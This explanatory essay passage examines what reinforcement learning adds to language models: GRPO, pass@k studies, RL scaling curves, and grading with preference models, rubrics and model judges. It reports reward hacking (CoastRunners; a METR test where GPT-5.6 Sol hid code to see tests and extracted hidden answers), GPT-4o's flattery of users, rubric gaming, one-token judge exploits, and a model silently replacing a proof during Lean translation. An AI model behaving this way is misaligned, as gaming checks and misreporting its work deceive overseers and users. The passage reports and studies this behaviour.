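SIMA 2, also from 2025, combines a game-playing agent with Gemini, Google's language model. It sees only the screen. In a new game, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores the attempts, so the agent can practise with little human data. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on many games had failed. Google DeepMind (2024) showed that the first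 SIMA could follow instructions in worlds generated by Genie 2 that it had never seen. SIMA 2 has done the same in photorealistic worlds, finding and using objects such as benches. These demonstrations show that skill carries over to unseen worlds, at least for short tasks described in words, but they don't test projects that last for hours.

Transferring skills from simulation to robots is harder because simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong. Engineers usually compensate by randomly varying the physics during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which turns to make, and the hand completed 60% of typical scrambles but only 20% of the hardest. RL has worked better for walking. Irpan pointed out in 2018 that Boston Dynamics' robots did not use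 RL, but the company has since added it to the controller of Spot, its four-legged robot. Walking and turning a cube are both single skills that engineers could simulate in advance. Togelius is open-minded about whether an agent like SIMA 2 will help with robots more generally, and says that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

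## What reinforcement learning adds to language models, and at what cost

RL from scratch fails when random attempts never earn a reward. A pretrained language model starts with an advantage because it can already solve some mathematics problems some of the time, and a program can compare its final answers with the known ones. Researchers call training on such scores RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the main method behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Critics accept that these models score better, but argue that RLVR only brings out abilities the models already gained in pretraining, or that further gains will soon require too much computation.

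### How a group of answers becomes a signal

Most developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16 of them. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and divides by the spread:

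$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result $\hat A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. It replaces $G-b$ in the simple update rule for games and is the same for every token of the answer.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computation the answers took.

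This happens often on hard problems. If each answer has a probability $p$ of success, a group of $G$ answers contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. When $p$ is 0.1%, that probability is 1.6% for 16 answers and 23% for 256. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these problems a dead zone, because the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no signal.

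GRPO can therefore only reinforce what the model has already done at least once, so it's natural to suspect that RLVR doesn't teach anything new.

### More right answers, fewer solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. They evaluated Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

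The RL models solved more problems than the base models (the models before RLVR) when each model gave one answer per problem. As the number of answers per problem, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 gradually fell.

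A made-up example shows how RL can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the rest. After RL, it has a 90% chance on 60 of those 80 and no chance on the other 20. Its pass@1 rises from 4% to 54%. But with 28 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems on average, and its share approaches 80%, while the RL model's never exceeds 60%. RL has concentrated the model's answers on methods that usually worked and dropped some that rarely did.

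Two further tests supported the same conclusion. The base model could solve almost all the problems that its RL-trained version could. It also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, although this test covered only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its pass@k score at every k, which shows that the measure can detect new ability.

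Yue and colleagues were runners-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and later work on RLVR usually starts from their result. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or longer interaction with an environment might do better. Their figures also leave a lot of room for improvement by selection alone, since with each of six RL algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

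### Where pass@k misleads

A model can get a right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would do better. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. So when $k$ is large, a base model that varies its answers can seem able to solve problems it doesn't understand.

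To guard against lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the image tests and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the RL model for 23. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems and the RL model for four. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, though the researchers could check only a few dozen problems by hand.

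Results on small benchmarks are noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, presents its own crossover as support for the selection view, reporting that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is a difference of one problem.

Even pass@1 mixes several effects, because every answer has a length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published RL models with the models they started from and divides each change in score into three parts. *Finishing* is answering within the token limit. *Reliability* is being right more often among finished answers. *Reach* is the number of problems the RL model solved where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the number where the reverse happened.

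With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit, and giving the base model more tokens often had the same benefit. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the RL models scored 68% and their base models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%. Where the base models already had enough tokens, nearly all of the improvement was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and 3.5% of these wins held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

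This is a preprint by one researcher, but it strongly supports Yue and colleagues. RL produced very few new solutions, even though a problem counted as beyond the base model after only eight failed attempts. But all the main comparisons started from models that had already learned long reasoning, often from a stronger model's examples, so RL may have had less to add.

The improvement still matters despite both results, because a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is of little use to anyone who can't check a thousand answers. The word "boundary" also suggests a sharper limit than pass@256 can measure, since a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will usually fail all 256 and appear unable to solve it.

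### Problems the starting model never solved

Other experiments have found RL models that stay ahead of their base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that led its base by 13 to 30 points on two mathematics competitions for every $k$ up to 128. Some of the Qwen models that Yue and colleagues tested came from the same project, so the crossover seems to depend partly on the model. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information, and its score with two attempts beat its base's score with sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a crossover at larger $k$.

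ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tested whether RL runs were too short. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Measures to keep training stable included resetting the policy and preventing the model's answers from becoming too alike. Liu and colleagues reported solution strategies that the base model lacked, for example on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. Yang later tested the second version of ProRL and found that, at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers. The two findings are compatible, because RL may add more on odd puzzles that pretraining barely covered than in physics and mathematics, which fill many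 textbooks.

The cleanest test uses problems that pretraining can't have covered. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape, writing new puzzles and a new programming language for the factories. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles of one type in 128 attempts.

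Plain GRPO failed, as the formula predicts, because every group scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model began to improve but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. From that point, they again rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

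At least 12,800 attempts failed before the model reached a nearly perfect score, so it is hard to argue that RL only made an existing solution more frequent. A critic can still say that the base model knew each small step and that partial credit led it from one to the next. This is probably true, but people learn most things the same way. The more serious limitation is that the researchers needed a score that rose before the model had solved anything. Test cases provide such a score for programs, but there is usually no equivalent for a proof or a business plan.

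*AuXSpec* (2026) found similar evidence with a larger model on a more practical task. It used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications for programs, which a computer can check by running them. The model solved more problems in eight attempts after RL than in 256 attempts before it. Of about 300 problems, the model solved 33 only after RL and one only before. The gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the RL model had almost no problems left to solve.

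Cai and colleagues tried to get models out of the dead zone. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems a model could barely solve and those it couldn't solve at all. They then showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems of each kind. Next, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

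Plain RLVR changed the average only slightly, but its effect varied widely between models. By the published scores, it raised pass@256 by about 14 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. Some of this variation is noise, since the AIME sets have only 30 problems each, but it is still a reason not to assume that the crossover always occurs. The method's success isn't evidence for RL alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model hadn't found.

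In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a teacher. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it reason towards that answer, and trained it to reason similarly without the hint. This requires no extra data, because RLVR already needs the correct answer. The method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions from 41.5% to 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. On biology questions, the two methods were nearly equal.

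The results at large $k$ vary with how developers train:

| Training | Problems | k | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why*: plain RLVR | 30 test problems | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Cai and colleagues: plain RLVR | Mathematics, average of five models | 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Cai and colleagues: teacher and curriculum | The same | 256 | 49.0% | 58.8% |
| *AuXSpec*: RL after fine-tuning | Program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
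| Sun and colleagues: partial credit first | Invented factory puzzles | 128 | 0% | 100% |

Developers can also avoid narrowing by changing what they reward. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a set of answers by its best member instead of the average. This rewards the model for trying different approaches, and it solves more problems. So the claim that "RL only selects" is fairly accurate for plain RLVR on small and medium-sized open models in familiar subjects, but wrong about RL in general. Only the leading companies can run these comparisons on their largest models, which get far more RL.

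### Putting known skills together

Even if RL only teaches a model to select more reliably among steps it already knows, it can enable the model to finish long tasks that it almost never finished before. Suppose a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 will almost certainly be zero. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

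The calculation assumes that the model can identify which step to take next, and experiments have given mixed results on whether RL can teach this. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored over 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Sun and colleagues had more success in getting models to combine skills, using programs that simulate bouncing balls, but their models also rarely found a qualitatively different kind of solution.

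Reinforcement learning seems to teach models to combine skills when they practise on combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and arrangements of steps they hadn't seen, although some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult.

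*Select and Improve* (2026) is the most informative about where the ability comes from. It gave a model examples of separate algebra problems, with or without some two-part chains, and then ran RL on chains of three to five parts. With the two-part examples, RL extended the skill to the longer chains. Without them, RL achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with work by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, who found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on whole tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on separate skills improves whole tasks. If that holds widely, developers will need to add long training tasks as well as short ones.

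### Training curves that level off

Whatever RL adds, developers want to know how much more they will get by continuing. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They fitted the following curve to the pass rate on problems held back from training:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ the rate after computation $C$. $A$ is the asymptote, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that yields half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B=1$, nine times the midpoint computation yields 90% of the possible gain, because $1/(1+1/9)=0.9$, and 99 times yields 99%. With $B=2$, three times the midpoint computation yields 90%, and more computation after that adds almost nothing.

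The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This seems to support the critics, since a developer can now calculate RL's ceiling in advance and watch a run approach it.

But the asymptote $A$ is specific to one combination of model, data and training method. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. The system that writes the answers and the one that updates the parameters had been calculating slightly different probabilities, and these errors had held training back. Allowing up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised $A$, and larger batches raised it too. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher $A$ and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

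Other changes only affect how fast the curve rises. The researchers also combined all their best settings and then undid them one at a time. Most of these runs ended at similar asymptotes, within a margin of error of about 0.02. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, though it still helped Scout. The effects of the settings evidently overlap, so a developer can't add up the separate gains to get the total.

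A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve fitted to it has to flatten eventually, regardless of any limit in RL itself. A model that solves every problem in a set may be barely good enough to do so, or far better than the set can measure. To see whether ability has stopped growing, researchers have to switch to harder problems and fit a new curve.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a different formula to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a given model, the share of problems it gets wrong, $L$, falls as a power of computation:

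$$\log L = -k\log C + E$$

This formula also fits very well, explaining over 99% of the variation. It has no ceiling below a perfect score, but it still implies steeply diminishing returns. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times the computation cuts errors by about a fifth, and halving them takes about a thousand times as much. Tan and colleagues found that $k$ grows with model size but that the growth tails off beyond 32 billion parameters. They also found that models can train on the same problems up to 25 times without doing noticeably worse than if they had trained on fresh ones, so a shortage of problems shouldn't stop RL soon. Both teams' data show gains slowing down, but whether the gains seem to approach a fixed limit depends largely on which formula is fitted to them.

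### Ten thousand times the training

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), argues that RL will become too expensive well before any such limit matters. He compares RL with *inference scaling*, which means using more computation when the model runs, usually by letting it write a longer chain of thought.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on the AIME. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation for inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more for RL. Both lines are roughly straight when each step along the axis multiplies computation by ten, but the RL line is about half as steep. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL.

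He finds the same pattern in a chart for o3, o1's successor, where about 10,000 times more RL raised accuracy from 26% to 88%. Ord's figure for going from 20% to 80% is a round one. The gains he reads off the two charts imply about 4,300 times more RL by the first chart and 7,400 times more by the second. He also notes that o3, with ten times the RL of o1, matched it using about a third of the tokens, and that GPT-5 matched o3 with a similar reduction. OpenAI hasn't said how much RL went into GPT-5, so Ord can only say that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

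The estimate therefore rests on a few charts from one company, OpenAI, and the training curves cover a single mathematics competition. Ord says companies keep most such data secret. Because other companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, he infers that those companies do no better.

To compare RL with pretraining, he uses other researchers' estimate that 100 times more pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, the same improvement would take a million times more RL. Each of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, so another jump of that size through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL.

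Scaling up RL added little to the total computation for training at first, because RL started so small. If RL takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached parity between RL and pretraining computation in July 2025. Khatri and colleagues put RL computation for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an earlier model, at 3.75% of pretraining computation.

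Ord forecast that 10 or 100 times more RL would produce one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which cheap gains would end. He expected further progress to depend mostly on inference scaling, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He notes that leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them, so answers that take 30 times as many tokens are a serious expense.

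The argument is plausible about cost, but it understates what RL contributes. Ord himself says that models can't make good use of very long chains of thought until RL has taught them how, so RL made possible much of the gain he credits to inference. Exam scores also measure only abilities that both pretraining and RL improve. RL can teach a model to operate software or recover from its own errors, and a developer may want those abilities even if they are expensive to train.

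Khatri and colleagues' results suggest the technical reply that the slope isn't fixed. They found that better settings made training more efficient and that larger models learned more from the same RL. OpenAI's charts showed half the slope with the methods it used in 2024 and early 2025. However, companies have presumably already adopted the easiest improvements.

### How little a right-or-wrong score tells

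Ord thinks RL scales badly because each attempt provides little information. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as next-token prediction.

It is easy to see how such a figure could arise. A score that can only be right or wrong carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is one bit at most, when $p$ is 50%. At a success chance of 0.1% it is about 0.011 bits. If the model wrote 16,000 tokens to get that score, it received at most one sixteen-thousandth of a bit per token. In pretraining, every token is an answer. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, about 45,000 times as much.

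Most of those 2.8 bits, however, are noise, such as the name of somebody's neighbour. Only about 0.36 bits per token are above the irreducible loss in the original Chinchilla formula, which reduces the ratio to roughly 6,000. The bits also differ in usefulness. A model already trained on a million proofs may learn little from another one, but a single score shows whether its own attempt worked.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Problems that a model solves about half the time provide nearly 90 times as much information as those it solves once in a thousand attempts, which is one reason to match the difficulty of problems to the model, as Cai and colleagues did. Partial credit also adds information, because a program run against ten tests can get eleven different scores instead of two. Shi and colleagues' method gives even more detailed feedback, with a signal for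 every token, by comparing the model's predictions with those it makes when given a correct line of reasoning. In chemistry, it reached 73.8% after one hour of training, almost exactly what GRPO reached after ten. In physics, its advantage after an hour was much smaller, at 62.8% to GRPO's 59.5%.

Developers can also train a model on the results of its own inference. Just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the moves its search had found, a language model can learn to quickly produce answers it first reached through long reasoning. The developer then pays for the long reasoning once. This works only if someone or something can recognise which of those answers are good.

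## Tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically

RLVR has taken RL beyond games, so critics have revised their claim that RL is narrow. They now say that RL works wherever a program can check the result, but that most valuable work can't be checked this way. Researchers trying to extend RL describe the problem similarly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, call it a "bottleneck of verifiability" and give strategic planning and philosophical inquiry as examples of work for which reliable rewards are largely unavailable.

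Tasks whose results can't be checked automatically can still be graded imperfectly, but RL is very sensitive to grading errors. For example, a program can't determine whether a legal brief will persuade a court, but it can confirm that the cited cases exist, and a language model can roughly assess the rest.

### What a weak checker does to training

Suppose a grader passes every right answer and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and the model is right with probability $p$. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong is then

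$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If the grader passes 2% of wrong answers ($f = 2\%$), about 2% of rewarded answers are wrong on problems that the model solves half the time. That share rises to two thirds on problems it solves 1% of the time, and to 95% on problems it solves 0.1% of the time. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate graders. To keep the share below 10% on problems the model solves 1% of the time, the grader could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers.

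The harm from grading mistakes depends on which wrong answers pass. If the grader errs at random, a right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.02 on average, so training moves in the right direction, but with more noise. However, graders tend to pass the same kind of wrong answer every time. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers that pass all use one trick, such as code that recognises the test and prints the expected output. At the start, the trick makes up about 2% of attempts and right answers make up 1%, and both earn full marks. If training makes both more common at the same rate, the model ends up passing every time, but two thirds of its answers use the trick.

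Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI described a classic case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Its agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

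Anyone watching a video of the game can see what went wrong, but a developer training a language model may see only a rising reward. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma recommends making the reward depend on the answer being correct, but this requires knowing whether the answer is correct.

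Reward hacking also spoils measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, here the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

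| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so training may not be the only cause. Still, automatic checks work better in software than in any other field except mathematics, and they failed on some of the longest and most informative software tasks. A program that marks a task may not check it reliably when a capable model is looking for ways around the program.

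### Scores learned from human preferences

The oldest substitute for a checker is a *preference model*. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the preference model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should choose it 73% of the time. RL then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores.

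The scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and RL moves the model away from those. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect. They let a large preference model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its choices. As RL raised a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, following

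$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond it, more training makes the answers worse while the score being trained on still looks good. Larger preference models and more comparisons raised the peak, so this limit can be moved by spending money.

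Predicting people's preferences more accurately doesn't help when people prefer the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A rubric replaces an overall impression with a list of criteria. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give five points for advice to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted and one for plain wording. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In a simple version the reward is the weighted share that it meets,

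$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known one. Checkable and uncheckable tasks are therefore less separate than the narrowness claim suggests. A rubric for a program can include both its tests and the readability of the code.

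Rubrics can help even when the answer is known. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a right-or-wrong score would miss. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards on closed problems with rubric rewards on open-ended questions worked better than training with either alone.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gained 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks. Early on, the model learned to begin by praising the user's question or describing its own answer as comprehensive, and the researchers had to add criteria against this. Someone has to anticipate or notice each behaviour of this kind, and writing good rubrics for specialised work requires the paid experts whose cost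 Patel complains about.

The judge is also a weak point. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes arrangements in which an outside model scores the answers, the model in training scores its own, or a judge compares two answers directly. The judge's blind spots affect all of them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models judging answers against a known solution would often accept a lone colon, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Zhao and colleagues discovered this because a training run had collapsed into producing such openings. Training a judge on examples of the trick nearly eliminated these errors. But that fix covers known tricks, and attackers kept beating the Go program KataGo after each new defence, which is a reason to expect others.

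### Rewards without labels

Some methods dispense with both answers and judges. One has the model attempt a problem many times and treats its most common answer as right. Another rewards confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues reward the shape of the reasoning instead. Their program sorts the steps of a chain of thought into groups by meaning, and links two groups when a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

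$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L},$$

where $C$ measures how often a group's neighbours are linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. They compared these rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using GRPO:

| Reward | Average score on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.5% |
| Match with the true answer | 71.7% |
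| Match with the most common answer | 71.1% |
| Confidence | 71.5% |
| Shape of the reasoning | 72.2% |

The results for the four rewards are too close to rank them from one small model. Using the true answers made almost no difference, which fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that RLVR often makes a model more consistent at what it can already do. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether RLVR can teach a model something new.

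None of these rewards measures truth. If most of a model's attempts share a mistake, rewarding the most common answer reinforces that mistake. A chain of thought that moves in a circle between three groups of steps has $C = 1$ and $L = 1$, so it earns the maximum reward of 1 whatever the steps contain. Wang, Li and colleagues report an average gain of 30.4% across five kinds of open-ended task on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. But a model judge produces WildBench's scores, so the reliability of the gain depends on the reliability of that judge.

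### Whether the skill carries over

Developers wouldn't need an automatic check for every kind of task if training on mathematics and code also made models better at other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. They then trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. The version trained with RL also improved at other kinds of task, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Imitation may therefore partly explain the poor transfer in the open models.

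*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from RL in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training of their own. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which covers the first three much more thoroughly. If they are right, RL on checkable tasks mainly improves the use of knowledge that a model already has, and helps least with unfamiliar work. All six fields have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to work whose results can't be checked.

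Proponents point to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models have to write whole proofs, not just final answers. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team emphasises general-purpose methods, and the article presents the result as evidence that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that are hard to verify. An interview on an investor's website is weak evidence about how a method works, though OpenAI's later results at least provide something to inspect.

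### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

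A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one and the other two relied on it. It also corrected 14 others. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without those, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem it fails on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

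People need to read even the verified part. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ with a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate that proof into Lean, the model substituted a correct one without saying so. Lean accepted the new proof, but that was no evidence for the original argument.

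Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For one estimate, the written proof uses four extra derivatives and the Lean version uses five, because their arguments differ. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

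Lean also can't check whether a theorem answers the question people care about. In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense, and called this part of another Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Novelty needs checking as well. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but the model had located results that were already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

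These qualifications are serious, but the claim that RL-trained systems can only do exercises with known answers fails even so, because Navier–Stokes had no known answer. A critic can still argue that mathematics is unusually favourable, since a machine can in principle check a complete proof, and few other professions have anything comparable.

### Persuasion and an enzyme

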